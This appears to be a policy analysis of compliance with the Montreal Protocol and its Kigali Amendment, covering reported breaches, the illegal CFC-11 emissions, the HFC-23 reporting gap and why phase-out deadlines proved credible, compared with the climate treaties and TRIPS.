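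The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (August 2026) lists the developing countries whose reported use was above a limit in 2025 and the cases still open from 2024. None of the cases involves CFCs or halons. In the one case involving methyl bromide, Argentina reported 19.2 weighted tonnes for 2025, when its limit was zero, and had not yet explained why. The use may turn out to be exempt. Sri Lanka had reported 34 tonnes for 2024 and then established that all of it was for quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation, which the treaty exempts.

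### HCFCs

Developing countries as a group are ahead of the HCFC schedule. In July 2026 a Multilateral Fund official told the Protocol's Implementation Committee that their reported consumption was 35.9 per cent of baseline (*Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure*, 2026). The limit was 65 per cent until the end of 2024 and has been 32.5 per cent since. The Environmental Investigation Agency put the total at 12,857 weighted tonnes. If both figures describe the same year, the combined baseline is about 35,800 tonnes and the group had to cut its use by another tenth to meet the 2025 limit, which the Fund expected it to do.

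By late August 2026, 103 of the 147 Article 5 parties had reported their 2025 data, and two of them were over the HCFC limit. Congo used 3.58 weighted tonnes against a limit of 3.30, and Equatorial Guinea used 4.63 tonnes, more than twice its limit of 2.05. The other 44 parties could add cases, since countries that report late may also have the weakest controls.

North Korea had not reported for 2025 either. In 2021 it exceeded its agreed consumption limit of 58 tonnes by only 0.03 tonnes, but in 2023 it consumed 57.76 tonnes when its plan allowed 33.2, and produced almost 25 tonnes when the plan allowed none. After the parties suspended its HCFC trade, it replied in December 2025 that its promised cuts had depended on equipment and technology that never arrived, and called the suspension "wholly unacceptable".

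### The HFC freeze

The first limit on HFCs for most developing countries took effect in January 2024. According to the Ozone Secretariat's anniversary briefing on the Kigali Amendment, almost all parties met their first targets. HFC production and consumption began to fall in Article 5 parties in 2023 and fell worldwide in 2024.

In late 2025, EIA counted 14 developing countries that had reported HFC consumption above their baselines, out of 122 with usable figures. Some of the figures were for 2023, before any limit applied, so not all 14 were in breach. The Fund was already involved in all of them. Eight had approved plans for reducing HFCs, five had money to prepare one, and the last was in the Fund's programme for 2026 to 2028.

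The table shows the HFC cases still open in August 2026, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Party | Year | Limit | Reported | Multiple of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | 2024 | 399,935 | 1,773,126 | 4.4 |
| Mali | 2025 | 399,935 | 1,571,571 | 3.9 |
| Cabo Verde | 2024 | 38,791 | 108,546 | 2.8 |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 2024 | 25,280 | 45,975 | 1.8 |
| Samoa | 2025 | 20,557 | 28,660 | 1.4 |
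| Saint Lucia | 2024 | 83,735 | 104,747 | 1.3 |
| Mongolia | 2025 | 57,309 | 67,925 | 1.2 |
| Guinea | 2024 | 1,798,954 | 1,836,016 | 1.02 |

The five countries over their limits in 2024 exceeded them by a total of about 1.5 million tonnes, nine-tenths of it from Mali. The committee will not judge Saint Lucia's case until its 2026 data arrive, because the parties made allowances for countries whose baseline years fell during the pandemic. Guinea reported that it was back within its limit in 2025.

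The list originally included Eritrea, Mozambique, Namibia, Uganda and Zambia, which all reported HFC use above their limits for 2024 but later sent corrected figures that put them below. Uganda's figure fell from 94,318 tonnes of CO2 equivalent to 35,728, against a limit of 39,432. Mozambique's fell by almost half, to half a per cent under its limit. Eritrea's went from 17 tonnes over to 4 tonnes under, a change equivalent to about one 15-kilogram cylinder of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant.

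Many of these corrections are probably genuine. Customs officers have to record dozens of blends under new codes, and a single wrong entry can double a small country's total. But governments have much less reason to look for mistakes when their first figure is under the limit, so errors that understate the total are more likely to remain.

Corrections to baselines have a more lasting effect. UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) gives the old and new figures for the eleven countries whose baseline data changed in Nairobi. Nigeria's average HFC consumption for 2020 to 2022 rose from 9.5 million tonnes to 19.3 million. Morocco's rose by 71 per cent, which removed an apparent breach. Not every change favoured the country that requested it. Brazil cut its 2022 figure by more than 10 million tonnes. Guinea raised its HFC figures but lowered its HCFC figures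 by enough that its baseline fell slightly, and it remained over the limit.

The freeze was also an easy first test because HFC baselines include a large allowance for past HCFC use. The 10 per cent cut in 2029 will be a better test.

### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 was the main gas for blowing insulating foam. By 2010 governments were reporting almost no production, but old foam and refrigerators still held a large stock, called the "bank", that leaked slowly. Scientists therefore expected emissions to decline gradually.

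They can check this without relying on any government. Stations far from factories measure how much CFC-11 the air contains. Sunlight destroys a known share each year, so

Emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about 52 years on average. At a concentration of 240 parts per trillion, sunlight removes about 4.6 parts a year. If the concentration falls by only 2.1 parts in a year, new emissions of some 57,000 tonnes must have replaced the other 2.5. Scientists use the same principle in their models, but also account for winds and the slow mixing of air between hemispheres.

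In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes. Leaks from the bank of CFC-11 in existing foam and equipment could not easily explain a sudden rise. The increase was concentrated in the northern hemisphere, and air arriving in Hawaii carried CFC-11 together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia. The team concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11.

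Later that year the Environmental Investigation Agency reported that 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11. It was cheaper than the legal alternative and made good foam. These admissions from individual firms could not establish how much of the global rise came from China.

In 2019, Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and their colleagues studied CFC-11 emissions from eastern China with data from two downwind stations, one on the Korean island of Jeju and one on the Japanese island of Hateruma. They used weather records to calculate where the polluted air reaching each station had come from. They estimated that emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, with an uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes either way. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, and most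 of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

The source of the rest is unconfirmed. The two stations receive little air from western or southern China and almost none from other continents, so the rest may come from China or from elsewhere. The method also locates where the gas was emitted, which may not be where it was made, since a foam plant can release gas made in another province.

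Making foam releases only part of the gas, and the rest stays inside the product. Illegal production must therefore have been much larger than the rise in emissions. The Protocol's expert panel estimated in 2019 that the rise would have required 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of production a year, comparable to China's entire legal CFC output in 1999.

China's government sent inspectors to foam makers and chemical plants and closed some illegal workshops, although it reported only small seizures. In 2021 Montzka's team found that global emissions had then fallen by 18,000 tonnes (± 6,000) between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, about the same as before the rise. In a companion paper, Park and colleagues estimated that eastern China emitted 5,000 tonnes in 2019, less than its average for 2008 to 2012. They attributed about 60 per cent (± 32 percentage points) of the global decline to the region.

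Chinese firms had gone back to making a gas that the Fund had paid China to stop producing. By Montzka's estimate, the renewed production also added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the bank, and much of it will leak in the coming decades.

### The HFC-23 gap

A larger discrepancy is still unexplained. Factories that make HCFC-22 produce a little HFC-23 as a by-product. It doesn't harm the ozone layer, but each tonne warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment requires its parties to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable from 2020.

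The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) compared what governments report with what is in the air. Its *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) gives these figures for 2024, except the estimate for other known sources, which draws on several recent years.

| HFC-23 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Generated at HCFC and HFC plants, as reported | 23,809 |
| Emitted from those plants, as reported | 1,003 |
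| Emitted from other known sources, estimated | 500–2,500 |
| Emitted worldwide, from air measurements | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

If the first two figures were right, the plants would be destroying or capturing about 96 per cent of what they make. The air measurements would fit that only if another source released around 10,000 tonnes a year, and TEAP found none large enough. Errors in the atmospheric method could not account for the difference either. The panel questioned whether the figures governments report include every source.

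Ten thousand tonnes of HFC-23 is equivalent to about 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about a hundred times the combined excess of the five countries that broke the HFC freeze in 2024. It is also nearly twice the 78 million tonnes of emissions that the Fund's first 91 HFC plans are meant to help avoid, according to figures a UNEP official gave in Kigali, reported by allAfrica.

HFC-23 emissions have fallen somewhat, from 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, published in *Communications Earth & Environment* in 2024. But they have hardly changed since 2022, and neither has the gap, which a UNEP report from September 2025 estimated at 10,500 to 12,500 tonnes for 2022 and 11,400 to 12,800 for 2023.

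China reported 938 of the 1,003 tonnes of emissions that governments declared for 2024, or 93 per cent. Its 23 plants averaged about 41 tonnes each, compared with less than 6 at the ten American plants and under half a tonne at the European Union's four. India has reported zero emissions for every year since 2021. TEAP couldn't fully explain the variation, partly because governments do not describe their methods in enough detail to show that they are counting the same things.

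The measurements again show that eastern China released much more than it reported. An account of the parties' 2024 meeting by IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, attributes 20 to 50 per cent of the global gap to China's unreported emissions. At least half of the gap therefore comes from other countries, or from parts of China that the stations do not cover. Industrial countries also make HCFC-22, so developing countries may not be solely responsible for the gap.

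In Kigali in November 2026, the parties adopted a decision that encourages, but does not require, countries to share emissions estimates based on air measurements and any analysis of where HFC-23 comes from. They also asked their Scientific Assessment Panel for further work, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The parties had made similar requests in each of the previous two years, and none of them required a country to let anyone inspect a plant.

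More monitoring stations would narrow the search. The Fund had set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects and $1.8 million to keep three planned stations running. But delegates in Kigali could not agree on terms for host countries, and the meeting adopted no decision on monitoring. Delegates had discussed who would own the data, which could become evidence against a host country's own industry, and who would be liable for it.

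### What reported consumption cannot show

Emissions can legally continue after reported consumption reaches zero. Old foam still leaks, airlines still rely on recycled halon 1301 to put out fires, and 39 parties used about 8,000 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2024 for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment.

Consumption also leaves out feedstock, meaning chemicals used up in making others. In 2024 factories still made almost 596,000 tonnes of substances that the parties have phased out, mostly as feedstock, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is about half the weight of controlled chemicals the world consumed in 1986, although the mix is different. TEAP assumes that 3.6 per cent of feedstock HFC-23 escapes during production, transport and use. At that rate, about 21,000 of the 596,000 tonnes would escape each year without being counted as consumption.

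Illegal trade also distorts the figures, because a shipment that neither the exporting nor the importing country records is left out of the calculation. The staggered deadlines made smuggling more tempting.

The trade records that governments could compare to find such shipments are incomplete. In 2024 exporting countries named the destination of 99 per cent of what they shipped, but importing countries named the source of only 72 per cent of what they received. The Secretariat offered 71 exporting countries a compilation of the importers' data to check for discrepancies, and 25 asked for it.

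EIA points to a possible large discrepancy. Developing countries have reported making more HCFCs than they consume in every year since 2014. For the group as a whole, the surplus should equal its net sales to industrial countries, which could use very little after 2020. Stockpiling can't explain the difference, because countries count stored chemicals as consumed. Some of it may come from differences in how countries record feedstock, or from exports that the buying country never recorded as imports.

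Nobody has reliably estimated how much illegal trade there is. The evidence is mostly seizures and industry complaints. In a statement in Kigali reported by KBC, civil society groups warned that illegal and mislabelled refrigerants were endangering technicians across Africa. A cylinder sold as a non-flammable coolant may contain a flammable one. The groups also complained of inefficient second-hand equipment, and a 2020 study of ten African markets found widespread dumping of inefficient air conditioners that used obsolete refrigerants. These machines create demand for gases that the importing country is trying to phase out.

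### Countries outside the Kigali Amendment

By mid-November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment. allAfrica names the 22 that had not.

| Group | Parties that had not ratified |
|---|---|
| Article 5, Africa | Algeria, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya, Sudan |
| Article 5, Asia and the Middle East | Afghanistan, Iran, Iraq, Myanmar, Qatar, Timor-Leste, Yemen |
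| Article 5, Caribbean and South America | Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Guyana, Jamaica, Suriname |
| Not Article 5 | Kazakhstan, Monaco, State of Palestine, Ukraine, Uzbekistan |

Developing countries have not been noticeably slower than others to ratify the Kigali Amendment. About 88 per cent of Article 5 parties have done so, compared with 90 per cent of the rest. War or political collapse probably explains why several countries, including Sudan, Yemen and Afghanistan, have not ratified. Iran, Iraq and Qatar are in the group with the later HFC schedule, so they would face no limit before 2028 even if they ratified now. Kazakhstan has not ratified the amendment but sits on the committee that decides how the Fund spends money on it.

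None of the 22 has a binding limit on HFCs, so their use of these gases can't count as a breach. Some of the newest members are also hard to assess. As of August 2026, the Central African Republic, Mauritania, Nepal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis had all missed the deadline for submitting their baseline figures. Until they submit them, the Secretariat has no limit to check their consumption against.

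## What made the end dates credible?

A deadline is credible if people prepare for it. An Indian compressor maker had to redesign its products years before the CFC limit fell to zero in January 2010, and its owners would spend the money only if they expected the limit to hold. Most firms seem to have expected the limits to hold, since developing countries usually met them on time and often early.

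Five conditions could explain this.

| Condition | How it could make a deadline believable |
|---|---|
| Marketable substitutes | Producers had replacements to sell, so a ban on the old chemicals helped their business |
| Early money | Firms received grants to convert before the deadline, and countries risked losing later instalments if they fell behind |
| Falling value of delay | Trade bans and the closing of CFC plants in rich countries made it less useful each year to keep using the old chemicals |
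| Automatic end date | The treaty already contained the final limit, so nobody had to vote for it when the delay ran out |
| Trusted review | Every country faced some harm, and panels that all parties accepted reported on it regularly |

All five conditions applied to CFCs at the same time, so the CFC phase-out alone cannot show which of them mattered. Economists have used patents and ratification dates to test some of them. Other evidence comes from chemicals and countries for which a condition was missing.

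### Marketable substitutes

According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, by the late 1980s CFCs no longer earned large profits for DuPont, the leading American producer. The patents had expired, and the company had researched replacements that could be highly profitable. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, thinks the industry generally was in the same position. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) notes that the companies that made ozone-depleting chemicals were also the best placed to make their replacements. The treaty opened a market for the new products while it closed the old one.

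Investment in substitutes affects who lobbies as a deadline approaches. Firms that stand to lose from a ban usually spend the grace period lobbying to extend it. But a firm that has built a plant to make HFC-134a wants its competitors' CFC plants to close on time, because CFCs are cheaper and would undercut it.

DuPont's interest in a ban depended on regulation. It had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new American rules began to look unlikely. In 1986 it said it could bring replacements to market in about five years if regulation made them worth developing. In March 1988, six months after governments signed the Protocol and just after scientists had firmly linked CFCs to the ozone loss, it promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

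If substitutes already existed in 1987, the deadlines held because they required little. Sunstein (2007) argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives and that an agreement was largely in their interest. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, said the treaty had pushed industry in directions that had seemed impossible two years earlier.

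The economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023) tested the two accounts in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*. She counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. She compared the counts with those for a control group of industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. Few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the number was not rising. Afterwards, patents rose by about 400 per cent relative to the control group and articles by about 500 per cent. A second method, which weights the control chemicals so that together they resemble the substitutes before 1987, gave smaller increases of 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles.

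Patents on the substitutes climbed gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Dugoua reasons that if firms had already invented the substitutes and kept them secret until they knew a ban was coming, they would have rushed to file as soon as the treaty was signed, before a competitor could. Consumer pressure does not seem to explain the increase either, because patents rose about as much for molecules that had no use in consumer goods.

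The comparison is imperfect because the control chemicals are hazardous air pollutants, which the United States began to regulate more strictly in 1990, and this may have affected research on them too. But Sunstein and Benedick may both be partly right. Firms could make the first cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs, wasting less and replacing aerosols with pump sprays. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners was harder. Chemists had known of the likely replacements for decades, but firms still had to test whether they were poisonous, find ways to make them in bulk and redesign equipment around them.

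Dugoua concludes that the Protocol worked in steps. The 50 per cent cut agreed in 1987 was modest enough for industry to accept and binding enough to make research worthwhile. That research lowered the expected cost of further cuts, so governments could agree on a complete phase-out in 1990 and bring it forward in 1992. Developing countries benefited without paying for most of this. When their CFC freeze began in 1999, their firms could buy refrigerants that others had spent ten years testing. Their later deadlines were easier to believe because compliance got cheaper during the delay.

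Some economists doubt that the treaty did much even in the industrial countries. *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch) found that the cuts of the late 1980s were consistent with each country pursuing its own interest, and that national income and two measures of taste explained most of the differences between countries. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) reached the opposite conclusion by comparing what emissions would be with and without cooperation. Sandler and Murdoch's result covers a period when the limits had barely begun, so it is weak evidence of whether a country would later give up its last CFCs.

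The pesticide methyl bromide shows what happened when producers did not want to sell a replacement. Gareau's *critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (2010) describes how its producers and American farming interests opposed a ban, and how scientists with links to the industry disputed whether alternatives would work. Industrial countries were due to stop using it in 2005, but the parties allowed exemptions for "critical" uses. CFC users had to show that a use was essential to health, safety or the working of society, while methyl bromide users only had to show that a ban would significantly disrupt a market and that no feasible alternative existed. In 2005 the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption.

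### Early money

The Multilateral Fund's grants reached firms before their country's deadline. By the time the limit fell to zero, a factory that had taken a grant had usually scrapped its old equipment and trained its workers to use the new equipment. Going back would have cost money, so the owner had little reason to press the government for an extension. The government also had to meet yearly limits to get its next instalment of funding.

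Pfluger argues that the London promises of money and technology made joining worthwhile for China and India, which had refused to join without them. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, a study in the *Journal of Environment and Development*, found that access to the Fund was a major reason China ratified. It also attributes the government's compliance with the treaty's procedures to the Fund.

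The same study also found that, in China, agreements covering a whole industry worked far better than grants for single projects because they closed major loopholes. For example, under single-project grants, one firm could start using CFCs while the Fund paid another to stop.

Research on other treaties is consistent with this. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022) surveys statistical studies of why countries ratify environmental agreements. One study, covering 220 treaties and 162 countries, found that countries were more likely to ratify treaties that offered developing countries financial or technical help. Another found the same for treaties with a fund. Stricter obligations generally reduced ratification, though monitoring and enforcement did not.

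Ratifying is much easier than closing a factory, however, and few studies have measured the Fund's effect on deadlines. Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman called it a "partial success story" in the title of their 1996 study, but the only CFC limit developing countries had faced by then was the per-person ceiling. They could judge whether the Fund attracted members but not whether those members would meet a deadline. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, notes in an assessment that independent consultants verify the results and report discrepancies to the Executive Committee. That makes the Fund's claims more trustworthy, although Australia is a contributor assessing its own spending.

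Nearly every poor country that joined could get grants, so economists cannot compare countries that received them with similar countries that did not. Donors may have paid for some conversions that would have happened anyway, since multinational companies were switching their product lines and local suppliers had to follow.

Grants also have less influence once donors have paid them. China's CFC factories closed early, while instalments were still due, but firms there returned to CFC-11 within a few years of the final payment. The grant had not made the alternative permanently cheaper, and the government had no further payments to lose.

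### The falling value of delay

Barrett gives most weight to the trade rules. A ban on trade with non-members prevents leakage, the movement of production to countries without limits. Because this protected members' industries as well as the ozone layer, non-members could expect them to enforce the ban.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions, had no such threat. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in one period had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. But Barrett calls this punishment self-inflicted, because the country also had to agree to its limit for the next period and could bargain for a looser one that cancelled the penalty.

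A small example, with invented numbers, shows how a trade ban can draw countries in. Suppose that joining the treaty costs a country 10, and that staying out costs it 20 times the share of world trade that takes place inside the treaty. It joins if

20 × share > 10

which means once the share passes one half. If a fund pays 6 of the cost, joining costs only 4, and the country joins once the share passes one fifth.

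| Share of trade inside the treaty | Cost of staying out | Joins without the fund (cost 10)? | Joins with the fund (cost 4)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | No | No |
| 30% | 6 | No | Yes |
| 50% | 10 | Indifferent | Yes |
| 70% | 14 | Yes | Yes |

Each country that joins raises the treaty's share of world trade, which makes staying out more costly for those still outside. Suppose three countries each have a tenth of world trade, and joining would cost them 10, 12 and 14. They will join only if the treaty's share is above 50, 60 and 70 per cent respectively. If the treaty starts with 55 per cent, the first country joins and raises the share to 65 per cent. The second then joins and raises it to 75 per cent, which is enough for the third. If the treaty starts with 45 per cent, none of them joins, even though their costs and the rules are the same.

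A treaty like this can therefore end up with nearly full membership or almost none, so the founders need some assurance that enough others will join. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argue that the Protocol's ratification threshold gave that assurance. The treaty could not take effect until at least eleven parties, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. The United States and the European Community together accounted for more than half of that consumption, so they could nearly reach two-thirds by themselves, and the treaty could hardly take effect without either of them.

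The example can also include a delay. If a country discounts future costs at 5 per cent a year, a cost of 10 due in ten years is equivalent to about 6.1 today, so the country joins once the share passes 31 per cent instead of 50. After ten years the cost is 10 again, but if almost every country has joined by then, exclusion from trade would cost nearly 20. A country that joined because of the delay then has good reason to meet the deadline.

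This part of the argument assumes that the parties would restrict trade with a country that broke its promise, as they would with an outsider. But the parties preferred to set new timetables, and they did not suspend anyone's trading rights until 2025. Countries faced a much firmer threat if they left the treaty than if they stayed in and fell behind.

The trade bans began in 1990 and some countries stayed outside the protocol for years, so Barrett's claim that members never had to impose the restrictions is wrong if taken literally. It holds better for the large economies, which joined before members had to enforce a long ban against any of them.

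Linking trade to another goal can also go badly. Barrett and Dannenberg show that outsiders who can retaliate with tariffs make cooperation harder, and may make it impossible. They also ran a laboratory experiment in which groups voted on whether to tie trade to a contribution to a common good. In one version, a single vote could impose the link on everyone, while the other required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. Groups in the first version imposed the link more often, but they were less likely to get everyone to cooperate and did worse overall. The Protocol's trade rules resembled the majority version, because the negotiators agreed on them in advance.

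Ratification dates offer a test outside the laboratory. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, treats joining a treaty as a choice that each government faces again in every period, with benefits that grow over time. In the model, one country's decision can speed up or slow down another's, and Wagner used ratification dates to estimate which happened. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, he found that early ratifications of the Montreal Protocol caused others because of the trade restriction, which is the pattern in the example.

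In *Why Cooperate* (2003), by contrast, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg found no sign that countries stayed out of the protocol to free ride on others' cuts, and little evidence that a country followed its largest trading partners. Their model of ratification allowed one government's choice to depend on others', but on their account most countries decided without regard to what others did.

The two results are less opposed than they look. A country's largest trading partner might not be the one that sold it CFCs, and once most producers had joined, a government had reason to join regardless of what any single partner did. Wagner's method also has a weakness, because countries can ratify at about the same time for a common reason. The creation of the Fund in 1990 gave developing countries one such reason, and the model may not fully separate its effect from the countries' influence on one another.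 *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022), a later study of the Protocol's amendments, found that countries ratified faster after opening up their trade. That supports a link with trade but does not isolate the effect of the ban.

The shrinking supply of CFCs had a similar effect on countries already in the treaty, because the amount that industrial countries could still make for them fell in steps until 2010. An importer in 2008 might still have had the legal right to buy CFC-12, but it had fewer suppliers. Makers of compressors and car air conditioners had also moved to other refrigerants, so a firm that kept using CFCs had trouble finding parts and could not sell to rich countries.

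This pressure worked better on importers than on China and India, which had their own factories. Those factories could have supplied other developing countries for years. The Fund paid China and India to close them, which is partly why everyone had less to gain by delaying. Smuggling also weakened the pressure, since cheap illegal CFCs kept old equipment running.

### An automatic end date

When a developing country's grace period expired, the next limit applied without any new decision. A government that wanted more time for all developing countries had to persuade the other parties to change the treaty, and either the industrial or the developing countries could block the change in a vote. Keeping a final date was therefore much easier than postponing it.

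The Montreal Protocol's limits are permanent, whereas Kyoto's covered only 2008 to 2012 and governments had to negotiate the next ones from scratch. Barrett argues that five-year targets are unsuited to lasting change, because a new coal plant runs for 40 or 50 years and its owner will plan for more than the next five. He also stresses that the Montreal Protocol required developing countries to reach the same end point as rich ones, while Kyoto set them no limits.

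The record fits this explanation. The parties have changed the schedules for developing countries many times since 1990 but have never postponed a final date for the whole group, and they brought the HCFC date forward by ten years. Countries that missed an earlier step received individual plans that normally returned them to the common schedule. A study of 55 environmental agreements, included in Bellelli and colleagues' survey, found that treaties with precise targets attracted more ratifications, perhaps because such targets made the commitment more credible.

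An end date binds only a country that stays in the treaty. A party can leave on one year's notice once it has been under the first CFC limits for four years. A developing country whose freeze began in 1999 could therefore give notice from 2003, before the first real cut. No developing country has ever done so. The text made leaving legal and simple, so the more likely reason they stayed is that they would have lost trade and grants.

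A written date also does not stop the parties from granting exceptions. After 2005, exemptions let the United States keep using methyl bromide on a large scale without any change to the date. Several developing countries obtained smaller exemptions when their own date came in 2015. The dates for CFCs may also have stayed fixed because countries found them cheap to meet, in which case the automatic rule was never really tested.

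### Trusted review

From 1990 the treaty required the parties to reassess the controls at least every four years, using advice from panels on ozone science, the effects of ozone loss and the available technology. In a 1997 study, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed this formal link between science, economics and technology and the procedure for tightening controls step by step among the Protocol's main innovations.

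Regular reviews can make an end date believable in two ways. First, a government that doubts the need for a ban can raise its doubts before the deadline, and if the answer is unfavourable, it would then find it harder to demand an extension. Second, the technology panel tells all parties which industries can already manage without a chemical. If other countries have been making refrigerators without CFCs for ten years, a government cannot easily claim that its own firms have no alternative.

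Agreement on the science developed during the negotiations. DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* recalls that the talks began when governments were unsure how much harm there was and what it would cost to prevent it. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*, a 2024 article on drug-resistant infections, says that the treaty helped strengthen a scientific consensus that was still forming, but that the treaty's effect on the speed of the cuts is uncertain. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* stresses how easy the harm was to explain. People understood skin cancer, and for most countries the expected benefits exceeded the costs.

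The shared harm from ozone loss explains the behaviour of rich countries better than that of poor ones. Fair-skinned populations far from the equator were most at risk, while China and India knew the science in 1987 and still stayed out of the Protocol. The harm helped poor countries indirectly by giving industrial countries a reason to pay.

The panels were also less neutral than their reputation suggests. Many of the technical experts came from companies that made or used the chemicals. This helped when the industry wanted to give them up, because these experts knew what would work in a factory. With methyl bromide, however, their industry ties gave opponents of the ban a voice in the assessment, as Gareau describes.

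### Cases with a condition missing

Each case below lacked at least one condition, so the cases give some idea of which conditions the deadlines did not need. But they are few and differ in many other ways.

| Case | What was missing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide in the United States, 2005 | Marketable substitutes | Exemptions for over a third of 1991 use |
| China and India, 1987–1990 | Early money | Both stayed out of the treaty |
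| Russia, 1996 | Early money and a grace period | Missed the deadline by five years |
| South Korea, 1992 | Early money | Joined before the ban on products containing CFCs |
| Taiwan, 1996 | Early money and treaty membership | Ended CFC use on the industrial countries' timetable |
| HFCs since 2016 | A trade ban in force | 176 of 198 parties ratified by November 2026 |

A credible end date seems to require substitutes. The methyl bromide schedule had a date in the treaty, a trade ban and the same system of review, but it still failed to hold in the country where users and producers resisted most. Firms had to expect that they could develop and sell alternatives before the deadline, though these did not have to exist in 1987, as Dugoua's patent data show. That expectation was much weaker among strawberry growers than among refrigerator makers.

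An automatic end date was probably necessary too, since firms could hardly plan without one, but it had little effect by itself. Russia missed a clear, binding date, and its factories closed only after foreign donors paid.

Whether money was necessary depended on the country. South Korea exported refrigerators and cars, so it had a lot to lose from the product ban that began in May 1993. It joined fifteen months before the ban, when its consumption was too high for Article 5 and it could expect neither a grant nor a delay. Taiwan had a similar export economy and no access to the Fund. For both, trade seems a better explanation than aid. The ban threatened China and India less because they had large home markets and their own CFC plants, and they said openly that they would not join without money.

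For most other developing countries, the evidence does not show whether the Fund's money or the trade bans led them to join. The Fund started in 1991, the bans on exports to outsiders and on products containing CFCs took effect in 1993, and many countries joined in those few years. In the worked example, too, when the share of trade is 30 per cent, a country joins only because the fund and the trade ban act together.

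Trusted review probably helped without being decisive. It made each tightening easier to agree on, and its atmospheric measurements later exposed the illegal CFC-11. But it did not bring China or India into the treaty or prevent the methyl bromide exemptions.

HFCs may eventually show whether a trade ban has to be in force to affect countries' decisions to join. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, an article by Barrett and his co-authors republished by New Zealand's Institute of Directors, argues that the Kigali Amendment is designed to tip countries into joining in the same way. Its ban long ago received the 70 ratifications it needed, but it does not apply until 2033. Governments may have joined early because they saw the ban coming, because they wanted grants, or because their chemical companies had new refrigerants to sell. Honeywell and Chemours, which took over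 DuPont's refrigerant business, held patents on some of the main replacements for HFCs and supported the amendment, much as DuPont had come to support an end to CFCs.

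## Why did temporary or unequal terms last longer in other treaties?

Treaties that lacked some of the five conditions behind the CFC phase-out offer a better test of which conditions mattered. The United Nations climate treaties and TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on patents, copyright and other intellectual property, both date from the 1990s and gave poorer countries easier terms. The climate treaties set no emission limits for developing countries, and that exemption lasted about twenty years. TRIPS gave developing countries more time to change their laws. Most had to comply by the original deadlines, but the poorest countries still do not have to.

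### Exemptions and delays

The legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani uses "differential treatment" to mean rules that treat some states more favourably than others (*Differential Treatment in International Environmental Law*, 2006). Rajamani's slides for a UN climate workshop describe three forms. Countries can have different central obligations, such as targets for one group and none for the other. They can share an obligation but carry it out on different terms, with some given later deadlines, later base years or a softer response to breaches. Some can also receive assistance, such as money, technology or training.

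The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries later deadlines for phasing out CFCs, along with assistance. The climate treaties gave developed and developing countries different central obligations. A country with a later deadline already knows what it must do and when, but binding an exempt country takes a new negotiation.

### The climate lists

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change listed about 40 industrial and former communist countries in Annex I, which were to lead in limiting emissions. A shorter list, Annex II, named those that had to help pay for developing countries' efforts. Countries on neither list counted as developing. According to *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani 2026), the lists were not based on criteria, and countries in effect chose their own category. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission targets only for listed countries and gave no date by which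 the others would have to follow.

The convention provided for a review of the lists by the end of 1998, but the parties could move a country only with its consent, and few countries tried to move.

- Turkey belonged to the OECD in 1992 and so appeared on both lists, although it was poorer than some countries on neither. It stayed out of the convention until the parties took it off the list of paying countries in 2001, and it joined in 2004. It remained in Annex I but never had a Kyoto target. It later asked for years to leave Annex I so that it could draw on climate funds, and ratified the Paris Agreement only in 2021.
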